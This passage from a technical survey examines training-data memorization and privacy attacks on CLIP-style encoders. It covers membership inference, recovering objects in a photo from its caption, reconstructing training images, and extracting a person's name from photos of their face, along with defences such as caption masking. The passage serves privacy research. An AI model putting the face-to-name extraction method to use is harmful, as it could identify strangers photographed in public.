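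The 0.07 figure also depends on searching captions. When CLIP searches the public images directly, both gaps double to about 0.14. Without a two-model result for this encoder, it is unclear which figure is more accurate, so 0.07 is better read as a rough estimate than a measured rate of memorization.

### Evidence from larger training sets

YFCC15M is small by current standards. The clearest evidence about larger training sets comes from a membership inference experiment in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* (Gomez, 2026). Gomez trained three CLIP models for 32 epochs on 4, 40 and 400 million image-caption pairs and set aside other pairs from the same source as non-members. The simplest attack predicts that a pair was in the training set if its image and caption have very similar embeddings. The table shows how often this attack scores a random member higher than a random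 non-member, where 50% is guessing.

| Training pairs | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| 4 million | 94.1 |
| 40 million | 62.5 |
| 400 million | 51.1 |

The best attack on the largest model, which needs the model's parameters, reached 53.5%. Earlier studies had reported far higher figures for large CLIP models, but they took members and non-members from different datasets. Gomez shows how misleading this is with a classifier that uses only the captions and never queries CLIP. It scored 98.4% when members and non-members came from different datasets and 50.1% when they came from the same source.

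Gomez also offers a proof that the similarity gap between members and non-members shrinks in proportion to the number of epochs divided by the number of pairs. The proof assumes one update per epoch, averaged over the whole dataset. Real training averages each update over a batch, which here had 8,192 pairs regardless of dataset size, so the proof does not fully explain the decline, though the measurement of the decline does not depend on the proof.

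These are averages over 27,000 members and as many non-members, so CLIP could still have strongly memorized a small number of pairs. Gomez also notes that the proof does not cover attacks on details such as a face or a rare word.

Larger encoders may leak more, which could offset the benefit of training on more data. Zhu and colleagues found that their PartCrop attack generally became more accurate on larger encoders trained on ImageNet. DINOv3 combines a very large network with a very large dataset, so these results are not enough to predict how much it leaks.

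### Encoders without a test

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a déjà vu test of DINOv2, DINOv3 or OpenAI's original CLIP. The same is true of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which learn from image-text pairs, and of Web-DINO, Franca and AM-RADIO. Siméoni and colleagues compare DINOv3 with these five and DINOv2, treating all six as leading public encoders.

The closest recent work on several released encoders measures what an embedding contains rather than what the encoder retained from training. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether embeddings from CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 reveal that two photos show the same person. At a threshold meant to accept about one in 10,000 pairs of different people as a match, simple classifiers could extract little identity information, though CLIP leaked more than the DINO models.

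A one-model test of these encoders would need images known to be in their training data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's, so Franca, whose data is open, is a more practical candidate. AM-RADIO learned by imitating other encoders, including DINOv2 and CLIP, so a tester would have to check the images those encoders trained on as well as AM-RADIO's own.

A company that fine-tunes a released encoder on private data can still train a twin, because it only has to repeat the fine-tuning. Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues did this with medical models in *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*. For each selected image, they compared the loss on that image between a model fine-tuned with it and an otherwise identical model fine-tuned without it. They found memorization in every combination of model and dataset, and the rarest class of images was not the most memorized.

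## Retrieving the contents of CLIP training images from captions

An attacker who targets CLIP can start from a caption instead of a patch of pixels. Jayaraman and colleagues adapted the déjà vu test to this case. They query with the caption of a training photo and try to recover what the photo shows that the caption leaves out.

Captions omit much of what their photos show. One COCO caption mentions only some workers making dishes in a commercial kitchen, but an object detector finds 16 kinds of object in the photo, including a soda can and a ketchup bottle. CLIP's training pulls the caption's embedding towards the photo's embedding, which contains information about the objects. If the model trains on the pair often enough, an attacker may be able to use the model and the caption to infer that the photo contains a soda can, without seeing the photo.

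### From a caption to a list of objects

The test has five steps.

1. Draw two training sets, A and B, with no pairs in common, and train a CLIP model on each.
2. Embed a public set of images with both models' image encoders.
3. Take a pair from A and embed its caption with both text encoders.
4. For each model, find the *k* public images whose embeddings lie closest to the caption's.
5. Run an object detector on those images, and compare the objects it finds with those in the training photo.

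Only the first model trained on the pair, so the second serves as the reference. (The one-model test that Kokhlikyan and colleagues designed puts a text embedding model in its place.)

The detector, Detic, can label about 21,000 kinds of object but makes mistakes, such as labelling polar bears as jaguarundis, a type of wild cat. If it makes the same mistake in every photo, a retrieved polar bear still matches a hidden one. Inconsistent mistakes add noise but should affect both models about equally, because the detector learned from different data.

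### Precision and recall gaps

Let *O* be the set of distinct objects in the training photo and $N_f$ the set of distinct objects in the images that model *f* retrieves. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|N_f \cap O|}{|N_f|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|N_f \cap O|}{|O|}$$

Precision is the share of listed objects that are in the photo, and recall is the share of the photo's objects that are listed. The sample-level gap is the target model's value minus the reference model's.

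Suppose a photo has the caption "An afternoon at the pond" and shows a black swan, a rowing boat, a bench, an umbrella and a bucket. The following results are invented.

| | Target model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct objects | Swan, boat, bench, umbrella | Swan, boat |
| Wrong objects | 4 | 8 |
| Precision | 4/8 = 0.50 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Recall | 4/5 = 0.80 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The precision gap is 0.30 and the recall gap is 0.40. Both models found the swan and the boat, which often appear at ponds, so the recall gap comes entirely from the bench and the umbrella.

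For a whole training set, Jayaraman and colleagues count wins and losses, as in the comparison of the one-model and two-model tests. The population precision gap is

$$\text{PPG} = \frac{\#\{\text{prec}_A > \text{prec}_B\} - \#\{\text{prec}_A < \text{prec}_B\}}{|A|}$$

and the population recall gap, PRG, has the same form. Two models that had memorized nothing would score about zero. The pond photo counts as one win, and so would a photo where the target model was ahead by a single object out of fifty.

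Precision and recall need to be read together. For a photo of birds on a wooden platform, the target model found 7 of 11 objects and the reference model found 1. Their precisions of 0.25 and 0.04 imply lists of about 28 and 25 objects, so their recall can be compared fairly. For a sheet of 100 icons of leisure activities, the target model found 47 of 63 objects and the reference model found 13, but their precisions of 0.26 and 0.43 imply lists of about 180 and 30 objects. Retrieving crowded pictures raises recall by lengthening the list, which may explain part of the gap.

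### Results by training-set size

Jayaraman and colleagues used two sources of training data. One was a licensed collection from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which provided training sets of up to 40 million image-caption pairs and a public set of 20 million images. The other was a filtered version of LAION, a collection of image-caption pairs from the web, which provided training sets of up to 50 million pairs. For the LAION models, they ran the search on two public sets, ImageNet and another 50 million LAION images. They trained every model for 200 epochs.

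The table shows the LAION results. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of ImageNet photos that the model classifies correctly by comparing their embeddings with those of the class names, without training on ImageNet's labels.

| Training pairs | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | PPG / PRG, ImageNet search | PPG / PRG, LAION search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.5 | 0.158 / 0.167 | 0.268 / 0.275 |
| 10 million | 25.2 | 0.091 / 0.092 | 0.159 / 0.152 |
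| 50 million | 56.1 | 0.038 / 0.037 | 0.059 / 0.057 |

Leakage falls to about a quarter as the training set grows fiftyfold, but VICReg's déjà vu score stayed about level between 100,000 and 500,000 images. Both experiments kept the number of passes over the data constant, so fewer repetitions cannot explain the drop in CLIP's leakage. The drop may instead reflect limited capacity, since the CLIP model has about 151 million parameters, or roughly 150 per pair in the smallest training set and three in the largest.

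Searching LAION instead of ImageNet as the public set raises the gaps by about 50% to 75%, because LAION images resemble the training photos more closely.

The two-model gaps for the Shutterstock model doubled between one retrieved neighbour and ten, then levelled off, probably because a single image can supply only the objects it contains.

PPG and PRG don't show how many extra objects an attacker gets, but a third measure does. Jayaraman and colleagues plot the cumulative distribution of recall for each model and take the area between the two curves. If *F* is the cumulative distribution and $\bar r$ is average recall, that area is

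$$\int_0^1 \big(F_B(r) - F_A(r)\big)\,dr = \bar r_A - \bar r_B$$

so it equals the gain in average recall. With the ImageNet search, it falls from 0.070 at 1 million pairs to 0.012 at 50 million. For photos with ten objects each, the largest model gives away about one extra object per eight photos.

### A few pairs leak the most

Even when the average gap is small, individual pairs can leak a great deal. To find such pairs, Jayaraman and colleagues used the model trained on 10 million LAION pairs to predict ten objects per photo. They ranked the training pairs by the distance between the caption's embedding and that of the nearest public image. Among the ten top-ranked pairs, the gaps could exceed 0.3, which for precision means about three more correct objects out of ten. An attacker could compute the same ranking with only the captions, the public images and the target model.

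Ranking the pairs by how many objects the target model got right produced much larger gaps between the target and reference models. Jayaraman and colleagues present this as a worst case, because an attacker wouldn't know which answers were right. It also exaggerates memorization, because choosing ten pairs out of 10 million by the target model's success selects lucky guesses as well as memorized pairs, and the reference model's success plays no part in the choice. Two models that had memorized nothing would still show a gap on pairs chosen this way. Applying the same ranking to pairs that neither model trained on would measure that gap.

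Jayaraman and colleagues write that an attacker would need access to the training data and two models, only one of them trained on the target pair. Proving memorization requires all of this, but an attacker who only wants to know what a photo shows needs just its caption, the target model and a public set of images. With only these, the attacker cannot tell whether an answer comes from memorization or correlation.

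### Masking words in the captions

CLIP's developers cropped the training images at random but left the captions unchanged, so each caption had the same words on every pass. Jayaraman and colleagues tried hiding a random share of each caption's words during training, and compared this with stopping training earlier, changing the temperature and increasing weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters. All the models in the table trained on 10 million LAION pairs.

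| Setting | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | PPG / PRG, ImageNet search | PPG / PRG, LAION search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 25.2 | 0.091 / 0.092 | 0.159 / 0.152 |
| 20 epochs instead of 200 | 23.6 | 0.082 / 0.058 | – |
| Logit scale 25 instead of 100 | 21.7 | 0.137 / 0.155 | 0.219 / 0.227 |
| Weight decay 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 30.3 | 0.085 / 0.088 | 0.152 / 0.143 |
| 30% of words masked | 24.1 | 0.034 / 0.038 | 0.101 / 0.066 |
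| 50% of words masked | 20.3 | 0.030 / 0.019 | 0.069 / 0.037 |

The logit scale is 1/τ, so a lower value means a higher temperature. Lowering the scale increased leakage and reduced accuracy, while raising it to 200 changed little.

Masking 30% of the words works best. It cuts both gaps by about 60% in the ImageNet search and lowers accuracy by 1.1 points. It also improves the model's performance on a benchmark of word order, probably because the model can no longer rely on a few particular words.

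The protection is weaker against an attacker with better images. In the LAION search, the recall gap still falls by more than half, but the precision gap falls by only 36%. An attacker could also query with many partly masked versions of the caption, which would be more like the model's training inputs. The experiments don't test that attack.

Small differences in the table mean little. The reported error, at most 0.003, comes from resampling the training pairs without retraining the models. In the early-stopping runs, the precision gap rose from 0.082 at 20 epochs to 0.103 at 80, then fell to 0.084 at 140, which suggests that results vary by about 0.01 or more for no clear reason.

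Early stopping would cost nothing on some datasets. Zero-shot accuracy for the 10-million-pair Shutterstock model was 18.2% after 20 epochs and 17.5% after 200.

### CLIPMem

*Captured by Captions* introduces a measure, CLIPMem, that needs neither a public set nor an object detector. It first scores how well a model *f* matches an image *I* with its caption *T*:

$$\mathcal{A}(f, I, T) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sim}(I', T')\big] - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{sim}(I, t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{sim}(i, T)\big]$$

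Here sim is the cosine similarity of the embeddings that *f* produces, *I*′ and *T*′ are altered versions of the image and caption, and *t* and *i* are captions and images from unrelated pairs. The last two terms correct for images and captions that are similar to everything. If *g* is a model trained without the pair, then

$$\text{CLIPMem}(I, T) = \mathcal{A}(f, I, T) - \mathcal{A}(g, I, T)$$

This score extends SSLMem, a similar score for image encoders, to image-caption pairs. The researchers trained most of their models for 100 epochs on about 70,000 COCO pairs, and 5,000 of those pairs were in only one model's training set.

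The highest scores go to pairs whose captions are wrong or vague. One of the top ten has the caption "I am unable to see an image above". To test this, the researchers shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 pairs. The shuffled pairs averaged 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the rest. Nothing else in the training data would lead a model to embed a photo of a swan close to a caption about a fire hydrant, so the model can match the two only by memorizing the pair.

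This is relevant to the retrieval attack because a poor caption leaves more of the photo for the attacker to learn. But CLIPMem, like SSLMem, is computed from the complete example and doesn't test whether an attacker could recover it. Neither paper checks whether badly captioned photos leak more objects.

The scores are also hard to compare between models. The researchers divide each score by the range of scores in the dataset, so a few extreme scores can widen the range and lower the average. A model trained once on each of 7 million pairs scored 0.425, almost the same as the 0.438 of the COCO model trained 100 times on each of its pairs. Repetition usually increases memorization greatly, so the rescaling may be hiding a much larger difference.

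### Whether the text encoder memorizes more

*Captured by Captions* concludes that CLIP memorizes more in its text encoder than in its image encoder. The direct evidence is an average SSLMem of 0.209 for the text encoder and 0.168 for the image encoder, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.209 as the image encoder's score. The comparison is also uneven because images are altered by cropping and text by using captions from different people, with no common scale for how much each changes the input.

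The paper's training experiments are also inconclusive. Using five captions per image lowered CLIPMem from 0.438 to 0.423, and using five generated images per caption lowered it to 0.424. For the second experiment, the researchers had also removed 6,000 badly captioned pairs, which probably contributed to the drop.

*MultiMem*, a follow-up from the same group, has better evidence. In its audio-image-text model, adding noise of the same strength to one type of embedding at a time reduced overall memorization from 0.332 to 0.294 when the noise was added to text embeddings, 0.312 for images and 0.320 for audio. This supports masking captions before changing the images, though the "images" in that experiment were plots of sound recordings.

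### Why the papers disagree about accuracy

Masking enough words to reduce leakage substantially cost Jayaraman and colleagues some accuracy. *Captured by Captions* reports that memorization can fall while accuracy rises, as in these results:

| Training change | CLIPMem | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One caption per image | 0.438 | 63.1 ± 0.9 |
| Five captions, used equally often | 0.423 | 64.9 ± 0.8 |
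| Text noise, strength 0.15 | 0.417 | 65.3 ± 0.8 |
| Text noise, strength 0.30 | 0.447 | 61.5 ± 0.9 |
| Text noise, strength 1.00 | 0.504 | 51.9 ± 1.0 |

The papers measure accuracy differently. Zero-shot classification compares images with embedded class names, so any damage to the text encoder lowers its accuracy. A linear probe uses only the image encoder, so it could miss that damage completely. The defences also differ. *Captured by Captions* suggests that masking lowers accuracy because captions with missing words differ from those the model is later given, whereas using five full captions per image avoids this problem. Captions written by GPT-3.5 worked about as well as human ones, so a developer with only one caption per image could use the same defence.

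The training sets may matter even more. A model that makes 100 passes through 70,000 pairs overfits badly, so almost anything that varies the data should help it, and help it more than a model trained on 10 million pairs.

The best setting in the table lowers CLIPMem by only 5%, without hurting performance. Jayaraman and colleagues found something similar with weight decay, which reduced the gaps by 4% to 7% while raising accuracy by five points. They also achieved a reduction of about 60%, but it hurt performance. The CLIPMem results include no reduction that large, though percentages on such different scales are only roughly comparable.

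*MultiMem* reports a larger improvement. Adding noise only to the 5% most memorized examples reduced memorization by 21% and raised the rate at which the model retrieved the right match from 36.9% to 43.3%. Adding the same noise to random examples changed almost nothing, so the gain didn't come from noise in general. Adding noise to high-loss examples instead gave nearly half of the improvement in retrieval, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from handling bad data better.

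On COCO, removing up to 100 of the most memorized pairs raised accuracy sharply, but somewhere between 400 and 800 removals, this became worse than removing random pairs. According to *Captured by Captions*, this happens because the first pairs removed mostly have bad captions and harm the model, while later ones are unusual photos that it learns from.

None of this establishes that an attacker would recover fewer objects. Showing that would require running the caption retrieval test on models trained with several captions or with text noise, and measuring their zero-shot accuracy as well.

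### How far a list of objects is from a near-copy

Jayaraman and colleagues accurately class their attack as attribute inference. Its output lists each kind of object only once, so a photo of one bird and a photo of fifty birds can give the same list. The list also leaves out colour, size and position.

Often, most of the listed objects are not in the image. In the bird photo, 21 of the roughly 28 objects were absent, and an attacker could not tell for certain which seven were present. Objects that appear in many of the neighbours are more likely to be present, but they are also more likely to be ones that could be guessed from correlation alone.

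The most striking example is a Shutterstock picture with the caption "Business Team Concept". The target model found all 34 objects with a precision of 0.83, while the reference model found five. The public set may have held a nearly identical picture, since Jayaraman and colleagues kept only one image per caption but note that many similar images remained. If so, the attacker would have a near-copy, but the model would have contributed only the link between a vague caption and one kind of picture. Producing the pixels from the caption's embedding is a different attack, which needs no public set.

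The test also cannot show who is in a photo, because Detic labels people but does not identify them, and Jayaraman and colleagues blurred the faces in their LAION and ImageNet images.

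## Reconstructing CLIP training images and identifying people

An attacker who knows a training photo's caption can also try to reconstruct the photo. *LeakyCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for released CLIP models and reports that up to 4.3% of the reconstructions from one set of captions closely match the training photo.

The attacker needs white-box access to the model and the exact caption of the training image. Both are available for many OpenCLIP models, which have published weights and were trained on the public LAION data. But LAION lists each caption with its image's URL, so the attack would reveal most about photos that have since disappeared from the web.

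### Searching for an image that matches a caption

Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) developed the basic method in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* If *f* is the image encoder and *u* is the caption's embedding, the attacker looks for the image

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \left( 1 - \frac{f(x) \cdot u}{\|f(x)\|\,\|u\|} + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(x) \right)$$

The first term is zero when the image's embedding points the same way as the caption's. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a larger λ favours smoother images. The attacker starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to minimise the objective.

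Kazemi and colleagues got recognizable pictures even for invented prompts such as "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals". CLIP almost certainly never trained on such a photo, so a picture that matches its prompt is not evidence that a particular photo was in the training data. They also found that models trained on more data give better pictures. Leakage of individual training pairs tends to fall as the training set grows, so the pictures probably depend mostly on general knowledge of what things look like.

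The objective doesn't single out the training photo either. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values and the embedding from a small CLIP model has 512, so a huge number of images have almost the same embedding. Some of them will match the caption better than the real photo does. The theory in *LeakyCLIP* assumes that every image has a different embedding. To support this, Chen and colleagues added random noise to 10 million images and found that the embedding always changed. This test doesn't rule out two quite different pictures having the same embedding.

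### The three additions in LeakyCLIP

The first addition is a smoother encoder. In an ordinary CLIP model, tiny changes to the pixels can move the embedding a long way, so the search tends to find meaningless patterns that happen to score well. Chen and colleagues fine-tune the image encoder on ImageNet to reduce

$$\max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(z) - f_{\text{orig}}(x)\|^2$$

Here *z* is a version of image *x* altered to do the most damage, and $f_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder. With ε at 4/255, each colour value can change by at most 4 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The fine-tuned encoder learns to give altered images nearly the same embeddings as the originals, which makes its gradients smaller and less erratic. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) supports this step with experiments in which the basic search produced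 mainly noise with ordinary CLIP models but clearly recognizable features with models trained to resist such alterations.

The second addition corrects for a gap between CLIP's two encoders. Text embeddings and image embeddings share a space but occupy different parts of it, so an image whose embedding exactly matched a caption's would be unlike any real photo. Chen and colleagues take 2,000 other image-caption pairs from LAION and fit the matrix *M* that best turns text embeddings into image embeddings:

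$$M = \arg\min_M \|U_I - U_T M\|_F^2$$

The rows of $U_I$ and $U_T$ are the image and text embeddings of the 2,000 pairs. The search then aims for *uM* instead of *u*. On 1,495 test images, the predicted embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to the real ones. Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem, but they acknowledge in a later version of the paper that the relation it proves doesn't generally reduce to one matrix that works for each caption separately, so the matrix is a useful approximation. Because it is computed from other pairs, it can predict what photos with similar captions tend to look like, but it contains nothing specific to the target photo.

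The third addition uses Stable Diffusion 2 to clean up the result. Chen and colleagues add noise to the picture, and the model removes it. They set the strength to 0.55, so the process starts a little over halfway towards pure noise. At this setting, the model keeps the rough layout and redraws the detail.

### How close the pictures come

Chen and colleagues compare each picture with the training photo in four ways, and call it "highly similar" only if it passes all four thresholds.

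| Measure | What it compares | Value for identical images | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and pattern, position by position | 1 | At least 0.7 |
| LPIPS | Features inside an image-recognition network | 0 | At most 0.45 |
| CLIP score | Embeddings from a separate CLIP model | 1 | At least 0.7 |
| SSCD | Embeddings from a network trained to detect copied images | 1 | At least 0.5 |

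SSCD is the most relevant measure for near-copies, since a good picture of a different swan could still get a high CLIP score. The next table gives average results for 5,000 LAION images. The model is ViT-B-16, one of the smaller CLIP models, except where the table names the larger ViT-L-14.

| Method | SSIM | LPIPS | SSCD | Highly similar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search | 0.042 | 0.973 | 0.010 | 0 |
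| Smoother encoder | 0.093 | 0.914 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Smoother encoder and linear map | 0.121 | 0.861 | 0.034 | 1.02 |
| All three additions | 0.151 | 0.819 | 0.065 | 4.28 |
| All three additions, ViT-L-14 | 0.095 | 0.863 | 0.037 | 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion alone | 0.104 | 0.811 | 0.025 | 0.40 |

The main result is that SSIM rose from 0.042 to 0.151. The paper's first version calls this a 358% improvement, but 0.151 is about 3.6 times 0.042, an increase of about 260%. The absolute value matters more, and 0.151 is far below the paper's own threshold of 0.7. The average SSCD is also close to zero, at 0.065, so the typical reconstruction does not resemble a copy of a training image.

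The averages can also hide how uneven the results are. On 5,000 photos from Flickr30k, a set of everyday scenes with human-written captions, the full attack on ViT-B-16 had an average SSIM of 0.065, and 3.84% of its pictures were highly similar. Those pictures all score at least 0.7, so the average for the rest can be at most

$$\frac{0.065 - 0.0384 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.0384} \approx 0.040$$

The basic search scored 0.029, so the elaborate attack barely outperformed it on about 96% of the photos. Furniture pictures had the highest average SSIM, 0.199, but only 1.46% were highly similar. A high average SSIM may therefore reflect simple, predictable layouts more than copying.

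### Whether a generic picture would score as well

Generic images from Stable Diffusion alone, without the CLIP search, score about as well on average as the full attack. For ViT-L-14, they beat it in both SSIM and LPIPS on the LAION images. Chen and colleagues write that their attack outperforms Stable Diffusion on nearly all measures, which is fair for the two smaller CLIP models but not for ViT-L-14.

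The case for extraction therefore depends on the highly similar pictures. ViT-B-16 yields about 214 of them, compared with 20 from Stable Diffusion alone, so generic pictures seldom pass all four tests. ViT-L-14 yields 42, a much smaller margin.

A direct test would be to run the attack on captions whose photos CLIP never saw. Chen and colleagues state that over 98% of the photos in their three test sets were in the training data, and they don't report separate scores for the rest. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) separates the Flickr30k photos that leaked into LAION from those that did not. A CLIP model trained on LAION ranked the right caption first 9.55 percentage points more often for the most clearly leaked photos than for the others. Running the LeakyCLIP attack on both groups would show how often it produces highly similar pictures when the model was not trained on the photo.

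Chen and colleagues offer two other pieces of evidence. In the first, they introduced a single spelling mistake into the captions. The SSIM of highly similar pictures changed 13.78 times as much as that of the rest, which they take as a sign that CLIP had memorized the exact wording. But an SSIM that starts above 0.7 can fall much further than one that starts near 0.05. Some of the highly similar pictures may also have been lucky results that a second search wouldn't repeat even with the same caption. Rerunning the attack on the original captions with different starting noise would separate luck from the effect of the typo.

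In the second, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro describe 1,000 LAION images in 1 to 25 tokens, and found that the inversion loss fell by about 2.3% per extra token. They take this as support for their theory that detailed captions increase memorization. However, Gemini wrote these descriptions after CLIP's training, so CLIP had not learned them as captions. The simpler explanation is that a fuller description of a photo makes it possible to reconstruct the photo more closely.

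### What Stable Diffusion contributes

LAION-2B was also used to train Stable Diffusion 2, so a near-copy could come from the diffusion model instead of CLIP. Diffusion models can reproduce training images, and a rough picture with the right layout might be enough to trigger this.

The results without the diffusion model avoid this problem. With only the smoother encoder and the linear map, about 51 of the 5,000 LAION pictures were highly similar for ViT-B-16, about 5 for ViT-B-32 and none for ViT-L-14. The ViT-B-16 pictures are the paper's best evidence that CLIP's parameters can yield a near-copy, although they still lack a comparison with unseen photos. Roughly three quarters of the highly similar pictures from ViT-B-16, and all of those from ViT-L-14, reach that similarity only after the diffusion model redraws them.

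Chen and colleagues limit the diffusion model mainly by making it start from the CLIP picture. In the formulas in the paper's first version, the model also receives the image embedding predicted from the caption. In the algorithm in a later version, it receives only the noisy picture. This constrains the model better, but cannot prevent it from completing a photo it has memorized.

The comparison with Stable Diffusion alone also does not settle the question, because in that test the diffusion model has no rough picture to work from. A fairer control would give it pictures from a CLIP model trained without the target photos. The diffusion model may be doing more than sharpening what the search recovered. Adding the diffusion step to the basic search on ViT-B-16 made 0.80% of the LAION pictures highly similar, but the rate was only 0.24% when the smoother encoder was also used. If the diffusion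 model were only sharpening, the better search should have raised the rate.

### Faces

Chen and colleagues also ran the attack on 500 people, taken from LAION and from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a research collection of news photos. The rate of highly similar results was 5.68% for ViT-B-16, 2.72% for ViT-B-32 and 1.02% for ViT-L-14. Since 5.68% of 500 is 28.4, the rate must be a share of pictures or attempts, not people.

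The paper gives no result for Stable Diffusion alone on these faces, which matters because some of the people are famous. Kazemi and colleagues found that the prompt "Hugh Jackman" was enough to produce a recognizable picture of the actor. Such a likeness can combine what CLIP learned from many photos, so it does not show that CLIP retained any one of them. SSCD should reject most such likenesses, but interpreting the 5.68% figure requires knowing how often SSCD wrongly accepts them for famous faces.

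### Membership from poor reconstructions

Even reconstructions that look nothing like the original photo might reveal whether CLIP trained on it. Chen and colleagues took reconstructions of LFW photos with an SSCD score below 0.10, compared them with the originals, and trained simple classifiers to infer membership from the similarity scores. On a test set of 140 photos, half of them members of CLIP's training set, the classifiers were 83% to 91% accurate. They scored a random member higher than a random non-member 91% to 97% of the time.

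These figures are far above the near-chance results that Gomez got for a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs. The results do not directly contradict each other, since Gomez's training images had blurred faces. But differences between the sources of members and non-members can inflate such figures, as Gomez also found, so the controls should be checked closely.

In a later version of *LeakyCLIP*, Chen and colleagues label a photo a member if they find a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, and pair it with a photo of the same person for which they find none. They keep all photos of one person in the same part of the data split and run the attack without Stable Diffusion. This design rules out differences between members and non-members in who the people are, how famous they are and which collection the photos come from.

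It does not rule out differences between the photos themselves. A photo widely copied online is more likely to be a standard portrait, while one without copies may show the person from an odd angle or in poor light. A reconstruction of the person's usual appearance would then be closer to the member photo even if CLIP had been trained on neither. Chen and colleagues could check this by repeating the test with a CLIP model that was not trained on the photos. If the classifier still worked, it would be detecting typical portraits. Like the membership tests based on crops, this test would not recover any content, even with a perfect result.

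### Linking a face to a name

Names are a good test of memorization because an encoder can't infer a name such as Hugh Jackman from a face alone. A face gives only weak clues to a name, such as the person's apparent age or background, which make some names more likely than others.

*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) presents an identity inference attack, which infers whether a person was in CLIP's training data. The attack needs only black-box access to the model, the person's real name and up to 30 photos of them.

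1. Make a list of 1,000 names that includes the real one.
2. Put each name into a caption such as "a photo of" followed by the name, and find the caption that best matches each photo.
3. Take the name that wins for the most photos.
4. Repeat with 21 caption templates, and conclude that the person was in the training data if the real name wins with at least one of them.

On three CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the attack identified more than 69% of 144 celebrities who each appeared fewer than 300 times in the data. It raised no false alarms on people outside the dataset, but Hintersdorf and colleagues found only eight suitable people to test. An attack with a 30% false-alarm rate would still raise no false alarms on eight people about 6% of the time.

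Their controlled experiment is stronger. They added captioned photos of 100 celebrities to a training set of 2.8 million pairs, kept another 100 celebrities out, and trained 18 CLIP models that differed in architecture and in the number of photos per person. With 75 photos of each person, the attack found over 95% of those included and wrongly flagged under 1.8% of those left out. It found about two in three with ten photos, and 24.9% with a single photo for one of the architectures.

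The single-photo result is the closest to déjà vu memorization, because the model can only have learned the link from that one training example. It also bears on whether an attacker could use a different photo of the same person, which the background-crop test leaves open. Here the attacker's photos come from a separate collection, and the attack works for about a quarter of people. But the training set is small, at 2.8 million pairs. On LAION-400M, the attack found about three in five people who appeared 25 to 50 times, and nobody has shown that it works there for someone who appears once.

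### Extracting an unknown name

Identity inference cannot reveal a name because the attacker must already know it. *Multi-modal Identity Extraction* (Webster and Furon, ICCV 2025) removes this requirement with an attack that uses photos of an unknown person and black-box access to CLIP's similarity scores.

The researchers first repeated the earlier attack on a more diverse set of about 8,000 people. Around 7,000 of them had names that appeared more than ten times in the captions of LAION-2B, and the other 1,000 were treated as non-members. At a 1% false alarm rate, the original design found between 45% and 55% of members, depending on the model. Replacing its 1,000 candidate names with about a million from Wikipedia's pages on living people raised this to between 53% and 61%. They think the shorter list causes errors because someone whose background differs from that of most people on it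 can be matched to their own name for that reason alone.

To extract an unknown name, the attacker tests the photos against the whole list of about a million names and accepts the name that most often ranks first, but only if it leads the runner-up by a wide enough margin. This works only if the list contains the right name. Choosing correctly from a million names gives about 20 bits of information, twice as much as choosing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table shows the percentage of names extracted when the attacker sets the margin so that 95% or 99.5% of accepted names are right.

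| CLIP model | 95% right, all photos | 99.5% right, all photos | 99.5% right, 10 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14, LAION-2B | 47.4 | 32.5 | 18.7 |
| ViT-B-32, LAION-2B | 41.9 | 23.2 | 3.0 |
| ViT-H-14, LAION-2B | 38.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| ViT-H-14, DataComp | 29.8 | 16.5 | 5.1 |
| ViT-L-14, DataComp | 24.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

"All photos" means several hundred per person on average, which an attacker could collect for a celebrity but rarely for a stranger. The figures at 99.5% vary widely because every wrong name must be offset by 199 right ones, so a few high-confidence mistakes can sharply lower a model's result. The 95% column more reliably indicates how many names CLIP has linked to faces.

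Webster and Furon also tested an attack that did not use the list. They fine-tuned a language model, Mistral-7B, separately for each person, rewarding captions that CLIP matched to 50 photos of that person and penalizing ones that also matched other people. For John Kerry, the early captions described other American politicians. The output included the right name for 9% to 13% of 4,000 people. After using CLIP to check the generated names against 10,000 others, they could extract the names of 5% to 8% of the people at 95% precision. Asking GPT-4o to describe a single photo reached 22% after the same check. In both cases the language model had to know the name already, so CLIP supplied only the link between that name and the face.

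These attacks output a name but do not reveal which photos of the person CLIP trained on or what else was in them. A name can be more harmful than a near-copy of a training image, since someone could use the attack to identify a person they had photographed in the street.

Blurring faces in the training data did not fully prevent the attack. DataComp's developers blurred every face they detected, yet the attack still extracted a quarter or more of the names from two of their models at 95% precision. To find out why, Webster and Furon altered the attacker's photos. In this test, the share of names extracted from the DataComp ViT-L-14 model was 36.3% with the original photos, 2.1% with a tight crop of the face and 0.3% with the face heavily blurred. For ViT-G-14, which was trained on unblurred faces, the tight crop still gave 25.9%. The attack on the DataComp model apparently depends on both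 the face and what surrounds it, such as the hair or clothing. Webster and Furon conclude that the blurring was too weak. A developer who blurred more heavily would also have to test whether the surroundings alone could still identify people.

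## Recovering inputs and classifier training data from embeddings

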